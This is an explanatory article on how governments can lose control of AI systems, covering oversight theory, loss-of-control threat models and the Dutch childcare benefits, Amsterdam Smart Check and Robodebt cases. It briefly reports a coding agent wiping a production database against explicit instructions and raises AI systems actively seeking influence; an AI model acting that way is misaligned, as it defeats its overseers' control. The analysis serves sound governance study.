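# Loss of Human Control over AI Systems in Public Administration

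## What losing control of an AI system means for a government

A government loses control of an AI system when the officials responsible for it can no longer direct, correct or stop it. Such systems include programs that work out who qualifies for a benefit, models that score families for risk, and chatbots that advise businesses on the law. Public bodies adopt them hoping to make services cheaper, faster and more personal. Writers on the subject use "loss of control" for events as different as a software agent deleting a database and the extinction of humanity, which causes much of the disagreement about the danger.

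### How authority reaches the caseworker

In a parliamentary democracy, the power to act passes down a chain. *Delegation and Accountability in Parliamentary Democracies*, a comparative study of 17 West European countries since 1945, divides this chain into four stages: voters delegate to members of parliament, parliament to the prime minister and cabinet, the cabinet to its individual members, and ministers to civil servants. Below the minister there is usually an agency with its own head, and at the bottom a caseworker who decides whether a family gets housing benefit. Accountability runs back up the chain, with the caseworker answering to a manager, the agency head to the minister, the minister to parliament, and parliament to the voters.

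Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, explain how superiors keep control of officials. Following the sociologist Max Weber, they describe a bargain in which officials give up much of their personal discretion and carry out orders they may dislike, and in return take little or no blame for decisions that follow the rules. The bargain depends on officials responding to penalties, which they do because they care about promotion, income and staying out of jail. Nobody can use such penalties to control software.

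Caseworkers always have some discretion, because no rulebook covers every case. They interpret vague statutes and conflicting instructions, and they bring different moral outlooks to the job. Schmitz and Bryson adopt the political theorist Bernardo Zacka's idea that this variety makes the state more stable, since some officials will question an instruction that others would simply apply.

When an agency hands a caseworker's decision to a program, the discretion moves to whoever wrote the rules, chose the training data or signed the contract, and those people may work in another department or a private company. A mistake that one official might have made in one office now occurs in every office at once. When a citizen complains, the caseworker can point to the system, the agency to the supplier, and the supplier to the agency's own specification. Schmitz and Bryson call a structure that lets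 responsibility disappear in this way an "ethics sink".

Schmitz and Bryson deny that AI makes such sinks inevitable. They argue that the people who design the technology and the institution create them, and could instead require searchable records and a human accountable for each decision. They even expect well-chosen software to make an agency easier to inspect than it was before. Their argument is about what is feasible and does not show what agencies actually do. They also warn that nothing in digital technology guarantees that the necessary records will exist.

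### Programs, learned models and agents

How much of this happens depends on the kind of software. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) sorts government systems into five classes by what each allows officials and citizens to do. The classes fall into three families.

People write every rule in a rule-based program, such as Florida's ACCESS platform, which handles eligibility for public benefits. When platforms of this kind went wrong, the cause was typically a rule that somebody had coded incorrectly or a policy that the software distorted. An investigator can in principle find the faulty line, but in practice there can be thousands of interacting rules, too many for anyone to keep in mind. A readable rule can also discriminate. For example, a rule that refuses benefits to anybody out of work for more than six months may deny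 them to women on maternity leave.

A learned model derives its rules from past data. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool, in Pennsylvania, gives families a risk score from 1 to 20 for child abuse or neglect. It uses logistic regression, a method that multiplies each recorded fact by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. Historical child welfare records determine the weights, which auditors can read to see which facts raise a score. Auditors cannot interpret the weights of a deep neural network in this way. An agency can learn even less about general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, because an outside company has usually trained them on data the agency never saw. New York City used such models to build its MyCity chatbot, which was meant to guide business owners through local rules, but did not test it enough on that task.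 Some of its answers wrongly indicated that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips.

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, using software tools, without approval at each step. Estonia's Bürokratt, an early case, began as a hand-coded chatbot, and its developers are adding a language model that can query the state's data systems to handle complicated requests. The long-term plan is for Bürokratt to coordinate the agents of different government bodies. An official can review a risk score before acting on it, but an agent may already have acted before an official can step in, so supervision has to shift towards limiting what the agent can access and monitoring it while it runs.

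Evidence about one kind of AI system often does not apply to another, and researchers are careless about this. In a sample of 91 influential papers, Rystrøm and colleagues found that 31% used one kind of system to motivate their work but studied another, and 41% drew conclusions broader than the system they studied could support.

### Why officials cannot always find the reasons

A system is opaque when the people affected by it or responsible for it cannot find out why it produced an output. Opacity can come from secrecy, when a supplier or agency withholds the code. A court order or a contract clause can end this. Opacity can also come from a lack of skill, when the code is available but nobody in the office can read it. Hiring and training deal with that, but they take time.

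It can also come from the nature of the model, in which case disclosure does little to help. *Soul of a new machine*, an article on self-learning algorithms in public administration, describes how such an algorithm learns. Every item of data becomes a variable, so the data form a space with a very large number of dimensions. The algorithm sorts and relates the items, compares the resulting predictions with known outcomes, and tries different groupings until the predictions fit, keeping the rules that work and discarding the rest. No human operator can retrace these steps, so operators can judge the machine only by whether its predictions come true.

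An agency in this position can still test the system from outside by feeding in cases that differ in one respect and comparing the results, or it can choose a model simple enough to read. Schmitz and Bryson point to such choices in rejecting the claim that AI is necessarily opaque, and they fear that officials who believe the claim will buy systems unfit for government. But Rystrøm and colleagues point out that simple models often reach acceptable accuracy by fitting the majority and neglecting minorities and unusual cases, which gives an agency a respectable reason to prefer an opaque one. An official who asks a language model for its reasons will get a fluent answer, but that answer may have little to do with how the model produced its output.

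### Control and oversight

Laws and standards often treat "control" and "oversight" as the same thing. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) distinguishes them. In their scheme, control operates before or during a system's use and aims to prevent failures. Oversight operates afterwards or at the level of policy, and aims to detect failures, repair them or create incentives against future ones. A limit in payment software that blocks any deduction above a fixed share of a person's income would be control, while appeals to a human reviewer and audits of past decisions are oversight. Oversight can prevent harm only if someone learns of a problem through it and has a control they can use in response.

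For a government, the power to change a system matters at least as much as the timing. An audit office may find that a model is wrong but have no authority to suspend it, so it has oversight without control. A minister may have that authority but no way of learning that something is wrong. According to Manheim and Homewood, control requires either limits set in advance or a person who can judge in real time what the system may do. They say oversight requires understanding the system's inputs and outputs, how its parts interact, and how it responds when circumstances change.

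In a human-in-the-loop arrangement, a person must approve each output before it takes effect. Manheim and Homewood warn that this sometimes gives only the appearance of control, with the person there to tick a box in a process that nobody designed around their judgement. They say a well-designed arrangement can work, but the organisation must then argue that its own does. They also concede that classification depends on where one draws the system's boundary. A human inspector at the end of an automated production line can count as overseeing the line or as the control component of one larger system, and the same is true of a caseworker who signs off a risk score.

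### Control of what, and by whom

Much of the writing on loss of control never defines control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) criticises this omission and offers a definition based on people's aims rather than the machine's behaviour. Under this definition, people are in control when they can set goals that are plausibly attainable but not already certain to be met, and then reliably achieve them.

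They derive four conditions for control, illustrated here with a benefits agency. The agency must be able to set goals, and to drop or replace them when they fail. It needs a working feedback loop of sensing, decision and intervention, in which it collects error rates and complaints, decides what to change, changes it, and checks the results. It needs enough capacity to respond to the range of situations it faces, a condition that the cybernetics pioneer W. Ross Ashby called requisite variety. Finally, the goals of its parts must be compatible. For example, a fraud unit judged by how much money it recovers can undermine the agency's purpose of paying people the right amount.

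Control depends partly on capacity, which is easy to overlook. A thermostat with an accurate sensor and sound logic still fails in a blizzard if the heater is too weak, and it fails in any weather if it takes only one reading a year. Similarly, if a program sends out 10,000 wrong letters a week and the appeals office can hear only 200 cases, the agency is not in control, even if every appeal ends in the right result. Chin and colleagues also distinguish what a system can do from what it will do in operation. For example, a legal power to suspend a model adds little if no official would ever use it.

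On this account, people can lose control without any machine gaining it, for example if fake AI-generated evidence flooded the courts. Chin and colleagues distinguish operational, tactical and strategic levels of control. In public administration these correspond roughly to the single decision (a family's claim), the programme (how the agency looks for fraud) and the direction of policy (how far the state treats claimants as suspects). A government can let software settle individual claims and still control the programme. But caseworkers may also sign every decision while nobody chooses the overall pattern. Steering, meaning directing outcomes over time towards chosen goals, concerns the programme and the policy.

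What counts as losing control depends on whose control is at issue. Chin and colleagues note that AI could strengthen a government's control over its citizens and weaken the citizens' control over the government. A minister might see a success where a claimant sees a loss of control, and both could be right.

The definition is broad, perhaps too broad. By this standard, a government that keeps missing its inflation target has lost control, whether or not it uses AI, and Chin and colleagues accept that such losses were possible long before the present concern about AI. Some social theorists make the opposite objection, that nobody can control a political system, only disturb it. Chin and colleagues reply that shaping incentives and conditions so that desired outcomes reliably follow is already control, though an imperfect kind. The account does help locate a failure, by distinguishing an agency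 that never hears about errors from one that hears about them and cannot act.

### Degrees of loss

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one existing definition of loss of control. Only 12 were concrete enough for the team, at the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, to estimate an economic cost. The team rated these 12 by severity (how many people an event harms and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun), and derived three grades from the results.

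- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience and is relatively easy to contain. Its upper boundary is about $1.4 billion, which is the inflation-adjusted loss at which a 2011 US government assessment counted a cyberattack on data as a national-level event.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage. People can still contain it, with difficulty and possibly at great cost.
- **Strict loss of control** is permanent and as severe as an event can be. The defining case is human extinction.

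Official definitions cover different parts of this range. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models refers to people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The International AI Safety Report, a multinational expert review, includes only cases with "no clear path to regaining control". Stix and colleagues cite a coding system that wiped a production database after being explicitly told to change nothing. That event meets the European definition but falls well short of the report's.

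The grades fit public administration badly in one respect. Stix and colleagues used the same estimate of economic cost to grade both severity and persistence, so their chart cannot show a harm that costs little but that nobody manages to stop. Wrongful decisions about benefits can be harms of this kind, involving small sums, poor households and years of delay. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that cost is an imperfect measure, and they exclude gradual human disempowerment because its cost is too uncertain to estimate.

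Government deployment is relevant to the stage before a loss of control. Apollo Research, in its summary of the playbook, describes a "state of vulnerability" in which an advanced system has, or could get, enough capability, access and permissions for a single malfunction to cause a bounded or strict loss of control. Organisations can create this state without any misbehaviour by the system if they use capable systems for high-stakes work and grant them wide permissions, because they underestimate the risk or want the short-term gain.

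### Two meanings of "who steers"

The question of who steers contains two fears. One is that people cannot steer AI: an official gives an instruction and the system does something else, or carries on after an order to stop. The other is that AI steers society. Here each system may do roughly what its owner wanted, while the combined effect takes public life in a direction nobody chose. ("Steering" is also the name of an unrelated technique in which researchers alter a model's internal activity to change its output.)

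*Capabilities and risks from frontier AI* (2023), a UK government discussion paper for that year's AI Safety Summit (also published online as *Frontier AI*), warns that AI systems may "increasingly steer society" against its long-term interests without any developer intending it. It argues that organisations hand decisions to AI systems because the systems match human performance or cost less, and that many users overestimate their reliability. As the economy comes to depend on these systems, keeping or reintroducing human control becomes more costly. Even wide recognition of the problem might not be enough to stop it, a difficulty the paper compares to climate change. The paper separately considers the possibility that AI systems will actively seek influence, which would be easier in a society that had already handed over many decisions.

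The UK government's paper states that it does not represent government policy. It records that many experts consider loss of control very unlikely and that some regard the subject as a distraction from present harms. Its examples of handing over control are recommendation algorithms that increase the consumption of extremist content and medical algorithms that misdiagnosed patients. Neither example comes from a ministry's work, so extending them to the steering of government is an inference. In its coverage of the summit, the Philippine news site Rappler still quoted the paper's sentence on the steering of government, along with the paper's description of current systems as black boxes even to their developers.

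### The argument in premises

Applied to public administration, the worry combines both fears. It can take this form:

1. Governments deploy AI systems faster than they build the capacity to supervise them.
2. Many of these systems are opaque to the people who use them and the people they affect.
3. The officials who review the outputs cannot reliably correct them.
4. Reliance on the systems becomes hard to reverse.
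5. **Therefore** humans may become unable to direct what government does.

Each step can be tested against evidence. On supervision, *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations* (2025) begins by observing that public bodies often lack the institutional capacity and governance structures that responsible adoption requires. Premise 1 would fail if audits showed that, before launch, most agencies had staff able to test the system, figures on its errors and a named official with authority to suspend it. Slow adoption would also count against it, since a government that deploys very little is unlikely to deploy more than it can supervise.

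An inventory could refute premise 2 by showing that the systems that matter most to citizens are mainly hand-coded rules and readable models, and that people who ask for reasons get accurate ones. Outside testing could weaken the premise by showing that officials reliably find faults without seeing inside the model.

*Soul of a new machine* supports premise 3 by concluding that humans are poor monitors of self-learning systems. It bases this on how the algorithms treat data, since their outputs come without an explanation people can understand and their biased predictions can end up confirming themselves. Experiments on actual reviewers would be more direct evidence. The premise fails if reviewers overturn wrong outputs much more often than right ones, so that person and machine together make fewer errors than the machine alone, despite automation bias (the tendency to follow a machine's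 output even when other evidence shows it is wrong).

In support of premise 4, *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), which treats AI as an agent acting for a government principal, points to lost expertise and sunk costs. Schmitz and Bryson add that the supplier may go bankrupt, lose interest in the product or use the government's dependency as leverage. Evidence against the premise would be a government that switched off a system after years of use and resumed the work at a bearable cost. Chin and colleagues describe a small example of such a reversal in business. The payments company Klarna replaced much of its customer-service workforce with an AI assistant, saw quality drop in unusual cases and committed to rehiring. But Klarna turned back quickly, presumably while people with the right experience were still easy to find. A government agency might wait ten years, by which time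 such people could be harder to find.

Because the conclusion is qualified with "may", one well-run agency would not refute it. It does go further than the premises, though, because it concerns the direction of government and they concern decisions and programmes. It follows only if errors across many systems add up instead of cancelling out, and if courts, parliaments, journalists and voters fail to force a correction from outside the agency. A case in which all four premises held but a court stopped the system anyway would weaken the inference without refuting any of the premises.

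## Two Dutch models for finding benefit fraud

From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a machine-learning model to choose which childcare benefit claims to check. In the same period the authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters, a scandal that brought down the government in January 2021. In 2023 the city of Amsterdam tried out a model that chose which welfare applications to investigate, and dropped it within months. Both bodies had the power to change their model or switch it off. Comparing the two cases helps show why officials do or don't use that power.

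### How the tax authority's model chose people

The Dutch state covers part of the cost of registered childcare for about 583,000 households, from a third for families with high incomes to 96% for the poorest. It pays in advance, works out the correct amount afterwards and recovers any excess. This suits parents who need the money at once, but it also attracts fraud. One criminal group brought people over from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses, claimed benefits in their names and sent them home with some cash. The tax authority's benefits office had been focusing more on fraud since 2011, and this case led it to increase that focus.

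*De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a 2020 investigation by the Dutch data protection regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, gives the most detailed account of the model. It drew on internal documents, site visits and interviews. A computer first drafted an award from the details a parent had entered. Once a month, the office turned these drafts into formal decisions and paid out, after the model had scored each application for the risk that something in it was wrong.

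Staff trained the model on past applications that they had classed as correct or incorrect, and they kept adding new examples. Each round of training produced a scorecard that assigned points to several dozen indicators, such as the distance between a family's home and its day care centre. The points added up to a score between 0 and 1, and officials manually reviewed the 100 applications with the highest scores. In another statement, the office said that officials in principle reviewed every application scoring above 0.8, plus the highest-scoring ones below that.

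Another indicator was whether a person had Dutch citizenship. Not having it raised the score, though the office's director told investigators that this could never produce a high score on its own. The model counted people with two nationalities as Dutch if one was Dutch, and it did not distinguish among other nationalities. According to *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021), the regulator's decision to fine the finance minister, staff had included the indicator because of what they had found in earlier checks. This is a weak justification, because a model trained on the results of earlier checks reproduces whatever suspicions guided them.

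The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens judged the indicator discriminatory, and also judged it unlawful because the office did not need it. A foreigner's right to the benefit depends largely on lawful residence, which none of the scorecards had an indicator for. The surviving records show the nationality indicator in use from March 2016 to October 2018. The tax authority dated its use back to 2013, but nobody had documented the earlier rounds of training.

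### A score without reasons

An official reviewing an application knew that the model had selected it, but could not see which indicators had raised the score. The tax authority confirmed this in writing. An official who knew that the distance to the day care centre had raised the score could have checked the address and closed the case. Without that information, the official had to search the whole file for an unspecified fault.

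Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) calls the model a black box. It was one to the reviewers, but the term is misleading about the model itself, because the regulator could read from the eight scorecards it obtained which indicators counted and how many points each carried. The office could have shown its reviewers the same information. It might have objected that reviewers who saw "not Dutch" on the screen would treat the parent worse, but then the indicator should not have been in the model.

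Parents knew even less. Officials asked them for more evidence of their entitlement but often did not answer when parents asked what was missing or wrong.

### From a missing signature to a full repayment

The Dutch model only chose whom an official would check, whereas Robodebt, the Australian scheme, calculated debts automatically. The Dutch debts arose from the checks that followed. According to Amnesty International, a missing signature on a childcare contract, or a late or incomplete payment of the parent's own contribution, was enough for the office to reclaim everything it had paid and stop all future payments. Officials read the law as all or nothing, and the Council of State, the highest administrative court, accepted that reading until October 2019.

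Suppose a poor family had a childcare bill of €15,000. At the 96% rate, the state would pay €14,400 and the parents €600. If the parents could prove payment of only €500, they would be €100 short, but the office could demand the full €14,400 back. A richer family with the same bill would have received less and so would owe less.

A further rule made the debt harder to pay. Reviewers could label a parent a fraudster however small the mistake. If a parent with that label had received more than €10,000 in a year, or owed more than €3,000, the office automatically added a finding of intent or gross negligence without looking into the case. Parents with this finding had to repay the whole sum at once instead of in instalments. The office used the €3,000 threshold only to get through thousands of requests for payment plans more quickly. Families lost homes and jobs, and some marriages broke up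 under the strain.

### Separating the model from the law and the officials

The model's direct harms were unequal selection, delayed payments and demands for paperwork, and they fell more heavily on people without Dutch citizenship. But if the law had required parents to repay only the disputed €100, biased selection would have caused much smaller losses. The strict reading of the law determined the size of the debts for every parent it applied to, however the office had found them.

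Officials also discriminated independently of the model. A special team looked for organised fraud, often by childminding agencies, using tips from the police, local health services and other parts of the tax authority. The team sometimes looked up risk scores to add detail to a tip, but according to the tax authority, the team did not use them to choose cases. It also collected the nationalities of the parents involved. After an alert concerning 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, officials investigated all 6,047 Ghanaian applicants. Amnesty International also reports that officials called families with Caribbean roots an "Antillean nest".

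Odds ratios published by Equinet, the European network of equality bodies, allow a rough comparison. Each is the odds that a person of foreign descent was selected divided by the odds for everyone else, so a ratio of 1 would mean no difference. For 2014 the ratio was 8.39 for the risk model and 16.10 for the special fraud team. For the finding of intent or gross negligence it was 6.99. The imbalance was largest for the special fraud team, where people chose whom to pursue, but the ratios do not show how much of the gap came from prejudice and how much from differences in income or family type.

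The number of cases also suggests that most victims came to the office's attention in some way other than through the model. If the model sent 100 applications a month to reviewers from 2013 to 2019, it selected about 8,400 in all. Based on the total and average payments described below, the state has since recognised roughly 42,000 parents as victims. The comparison is rough, because the rule about scores above 0.8 may have brought in more cases. Amnesty International, the model's best-known critic, likewise describes the model as a small but important part of the scandal.

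Officials had a financial reason to be harsh. The tax authority had to show that its new fraud detection paid for itself through the money it recovered, so a wrongful demand counted as a success if the parent paid it.

### Warnings, inquiries and compensation

Public bodies could see the harm without understanding the model. In 2016 and 2017, four public advisory bodies warned that the benefits system could quickly push people into serious debt. The National Ombudsman reported in 2017 on the disproportionately harsh treatment of 232 families.

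The regulator needed to understand the model, but the tax authority gave it false information. In July 2017 the tax authority said that nationality was not a criterion for extra checks and that it held no data on second nationalities. The office's director corrected this only in April 2019. In January 2020 the office's systems still held second nationalities for 110,000 Dutch citizens. Nextens' *Fiscus werkte tegen in het onderzoek van de Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens* quotes the regulator's chair, Aleid Wolfsen, as saying the tax authority had put investigators on the wrong track several times.

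The scandal became public in 2018. A parliamentary committee appointed in July 2020 published its report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), that December. It found that rigid enforcement had left almost no room for individual circumstances, and that for years parents had no real chance of proving their innocence. The cabinet resigned in January 2021. A broader parliamentary inquiry in 2024, *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law"), blamed government, parliament and the courts.

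Holla's *Tijdlijn 5 jaar AVG* (2023), a law firm's timeline of privacy cases, lists the two fines that followed. The first, of €2.75 million in December 2021, was for the unlawful use of nationality, including in the risk model. The second, of €3.7 million in April 2022, was a record, and Nextens remarked that the government was in effect fining itself. This fine concerned a separate blacklist of suspected fraudsters, which held inaccurate and poorly secured data on more than 240,000 people.

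Compensation has cost far more. Each recognised parent receives at least €30,000. The recovery agency had assessed all of its more than 69,000 applications by the end of 2025, according to a letter published by the Staten-Generaal, the Dutch parliament. Government answers published by the Eerste Kamer (2026), the upper house, put the average payment at about €40,400 and the total at over €1.7 billion. About 60% of recognised parents received exactly the minimum. Some parents are still claiming for further losses, and the target for finishing is the end of 2027, according to questions from the Tweede Kamer (2026), the lower house. The government has budgeted about €11.3 billion for the whole operation.

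The tax authority still selects cases automatically. In August 2025 the regulator urgently asked it for a plan to test its selection tools against privacy law (*Verzoek tot het maken van een plan*, 2025). The authority submitted the plan on 1 December, the deadline (*Beoordeling Plan van Aanpak*, 2026). The regulator had to ask for this nearly five years after the cabinet fell, which suggests the authority had not yet tested these tools properly.

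### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam set out to avoid a repeat. According to Trouw's *The story behind Amsterdam's abandoned efforts to use AI*, the city wanted a fair and ethical model, developed openly. The model, Smart Check, would first screen welfare applications and pass doubtful ones to an investigator, who could ask for bank statements or visit the applicant's home. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find a problem in a larger share of those it investigated. It also wanted the model to avoid bias and outperform its caseworkers.

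*Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, by the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, explains the design and tests the results. Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that learns how much each feature adds to or subtracts from the score and sums these contributions, so staff can see what drove a result. It used 15 features, covering matters such as housing, income, assets and earlier benefits. None recorded gender, nationality or ethnic background, though the designers knew some features might stand in for them. Applications that scored above 0.56 went forward for investigation.

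The city's *Researchworthiness* entry in the national Algorithm Register describes the human steps. One employee checked whether a flagged application deserved investigation, another investigated, and a third decided on the benefit. Staff received training and written instructions not to rely too much on the model. Before the pilot, the city assessed the model's effects on privacy and human rights.

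The training data overrepresented cases labelled "investigation worthy". They came from past investigations, where more than half the cases had that label, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The city also admitted that the label was open to interpretation.

Whether the first version was biased depended on the measure. Lighthouse Reports obtained these figures for applicants with and without Dutch nationality:

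| Measure | What it counts | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Share of the group that the model flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False positive share | Share of the whole group that it flagged wrongly | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False positive rate | Share flagged among people who needed no investigation | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| False discovery rate | Share of flags that were wrong | 39.60% | 33.33% |

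The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse by the first three measures, but it treated Dutch applicants worse by the last, because flags against Dutch applicants were more often wrong. The false positive share equals the false positive rate multiplied by the share of the group that needs no investigation. In these data, about 53% of Dutch applicants and 40% of non-Dutch applicants needed no investigation. If the city made the false positive shares equal, the false positive rates would therefore have to differ, unless the model produced no false positives. An imperfect model cannot equalise every measure when the groups differ in this way. Lighthouse Reports makes the stronger claim that reducing bias on one measure always increases it on another, which this arithmetic does not show.

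Amsterdam chose the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and experts re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship about 30% more often than citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. Caseworkers had a different bias, wrongly investigating women more often than men and non-Dutch applicants slightly less often than Dutch ones.

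The city then reweighted the training data. Among past cases that had deserved investigation, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one, and it did the reverse among cases that had not. The retrained model wrongly flagged the two groups at almost the same rate. But the gap in false discovery rates grew considerably, and so did the gap between full-time parents and other applicants.

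In the summer of 2023 the city used the corrected model on all incoming applications. (Lighthouse Reports dates the pilot from June to August; the register lists it as April to July.) The bias reappeared in the opposite direction, with the model now wrongly flagging Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. The number of investigations rose, but the chance of an investigation finding a problem hardly changed. In late November the city announced that it was shelving Smart Check.

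The extra investigations probably occurred because the city had set the threshold using data that greatly overrepresented problem cases. A higher threshold would have reduced the number of flags. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, but chance may have played a part because the pilot lasted only a few months.

### The objection of principle

Amsterdam's Participation Council, an advisory body of welfare clients and their advocates, opposed Smart Check, but the city ran the pilot anyway. *L'expérience de l'aide sociale basée sur l'IA* (Braun, Geiger and Guo, 2025) reports that Hans de Zwart, a digital rights campaigner who had informally advised the city for almost two years, was shocked to learn that it planned to score every welfare applicant. In the English version, republished by 1619 Education, he regards the system as a threat to applicants' rights that no technical adjustment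 could remove.

This objection would stand even if the pilot had succeeded. An unbiased model would still have treated everyone who asked for help as a possible cheat and given each a score. The city could reply that caseworkers already screened every applicant and had biases of their own. But a model's mistakes affect all applicants, not just those one caseworker sees. Safeguards may do little to win recipients' trust. A study of benefit recipients, summarised in the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged*, found that even a right of appeal raised their trust in such systems only slightly.

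### Why Amsterdam stopped

Before the pilot began, Amsterdam defined success as fewer investigations, better-founded ones and no unfair burden on any group. The pilot failed on all three. The tax authority judged its fraud work by the money it brought in, and wrongful demands increased that amount. Amsterdam could also easily return to its old process because the pilot had lasted only months, the caseworkers who used to do the screening were still there, and no budget depended on the model's results.

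Outsiders could also check the city's work. When Lighthouse Reports requested the code and documents in January 2023, the city handed them over at once, and it later ran the journalists' tests on data that privacy law prevented it from sharing. The journalists still had to trust the city's figures, and the city could not fully reproduce some of its own results. Even so, the city was much more open than the tax authority had been in its false letter of 2017.

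Opacity explains less of the difference than institutional pressure does. Staff at the tax authority could read the scorecards and change the model. In 2018 they removed the citizenship indicator because retraining showed that it no longer helped to predict errors, while complaints about discrimination were still unresolved. Anyone who read the Ombudsman's report could see the harm to families by 2017. Amsterdam's model was designed to be readable, yet nobody could fully explain why its bias had reversed, and the city stopped because it had measured the results.

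Opacity did prolong the scandal. Reviewers could not question a score, parents could not answer an accusation that nobody would explain, and a false answer delayed the regulator by almost two years. But most of this opacity came from the office's own secrecy. The tax authority kept control of its model throughout, while parents lost control over their dealings with the state and parliament failed for years to correct the officials who answered to it.

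The comparison is limited because Amsterdam ended a short local trial rather than a model it had relied on for years, and a national scandal had already shown Dutch politicians the harm such a system could do. Ending the trial also did not remove the bias from the city's welfare checks, because the city went back to caseworkers who had wrongly investigated women more often than men.

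## Australia's automated welfare debts

From July 2015 to November 2019, the Australian government used an automated system, which became known as Robodebt, to claim debts from current and former welfare recipients. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The scheme ran for more than four years even though its central calculation only divided one number by another and government lawyers had doubted its legality before it began. This makes it a useful case for testing how much opacity matters.

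The Department of Human Services designed and ran the system through Centrelink, its welfare payments service, while the Department of Social Services was responsible for welfare policy.

### From a tax record to a debt notice

Under Australian law, a person's benefit depends on what they actually earned in each fortnight, so that someone who earns nothing for two weeks gets help in those two weeks. Recipients declared their earnings fortnight by fortnight. Employers reported a total to the tax office, often for the whole financial year. A Royal Commission, Australia's highest form of public inquiry, later described how the system used the two sets of records. Its account, reproduced in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), comes down to five steps:

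1. A computer compared the income that employers had reported with the income that the person had declared.
2. If the two differed, the department sent a letter telling the person to go online and explain the difference.
3. If the person did not reply, could not explain the difference or accepted the employer's figure, the system spread that figure evenly over the period the employer had given. For a full year, this meant dividing by 26.
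4. In any fortnight where the averaged income was more than the person could earn without losing benefit, the system assumed an overpayment. It then raised a debt, often with a 10% penalty.
5. The department recovered the money from current benefits or tax refunds, or sent in debt collectors.

Suppose a person earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights of the year and claims benefits for the other 13, truthfully declaring no income. Their employer reports A$26,000 for the year, and dividing by 26 gives A$1,000 for every fortnight, including the 13 without work.

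Suppose also that the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100. (The real rules were more complicated.) An income of A$1,000 would reduce the benefit by A$450. The system would therefore calculate an overpayment of A$450 in each of 13 fortnights, or A$5,850 in all, and the penalty would raise this to A$6,435, even though the person owes nothing.

Averaging is reliable only for people who earn the same amount every fortnight, and many people on benefits have casual or intermittent work. Deanna Amato, who later took the government to court, was told she owed A$2,754. When the department recalculated the debt, it found she had been overpaid A$1.48, according to SBS's *Government defeated in landmark robo-debt test case*.

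### The missing checks and the promised savings

The department had compared tax and benefit records for years before Robodebt, but it had used a mismatch only as a reason to investigate. Each year officers reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files. An officer would read the file and contact the recipient. If that did not settle the matter, the officer would require the employer to say exactly when it had paid the wages. Parliament of Australia's *Data matching*, part of a Senate committee's report, records that the department dropped the requirement that an officer verify income in this way.

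Recipients now had to disprove the debt themselves, with payslips up to five years old, though the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Some could not get copies because their employers had closed, and others were embarrassed to tell an old boss that they had been on welfare. Staff left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters to push people online. In January 2017, a Centrelink employee told a journalist that officers were not allowed to check the system's results against evidence people had already supplied, according to Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*.

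The savings depended on doing without these checks. In its May 2015 budget the government expected A$1.7 billion over five years from a package of welfare measures, most of it from Robodebt. The plan was to review 866,857 mismatches from three financial years and save A$1.1 billion before costs, or about A$1,270 per mismatch. At the old rate of 20,000 files a year, officers would have needed 43 years to review them. The savings estimate was also too optimistic, because officers had already reviewed the largest mismatches from those years and had probably found most of the money.

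In a 2015 pilot, only about 40% of people contacted the department, so it could expect about 60% of reviews to end in debts based on averaging. The department launched the online system in September 2016 without properly evaluating the pilot, and was soon sending 20,000 letters a week. By late January 2017, 76% of the people who had gone through the online system had debts based on averaging. Wrong debts counted towards decision-makers' measures of success, which the Royal Commission, as quoted by Self Employed Australia, identified as the number of reviews completed and the amount saved.

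### Legal advice that officials set aside

Human Services first raised the idea with Social Services in late 2014. In-house lawyers at Social Services replied that averaging might be inconsistent with the law, which required the use of actual fortnightly income. Separate policy advice noted that debts calculated this way might be wrong. In February 2015 a briefing to the two responsible ministers stated that the plan would need new legislation. One of them, Scott Morrison, later prime minister, signed it and agreed that the departments should work on the necessary changes.

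That legislation would have had to retrospectively change the terms on which people had received their benefits. The Royal Commission thought the legislation would certainly have met opposition in parliament and among the public. Officials avoided the problem by leaving averaging out of the proposal that went to a Cabinet committee in March 2015. The proposal stated that no legislation was necessary and that the way of calculating overpayments would not change. The committee approved it on 25 March.

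By the end of 2016, newspapers had reported many cases of people with demonstrably wrong debts. The Australian Council of Social Service, which represents community welfare organisations, wrote to the minister explaining why averaging produced these errors. In January 2017 Human Services paused the online system to fix some of its problems, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), but the department kept using averaging.

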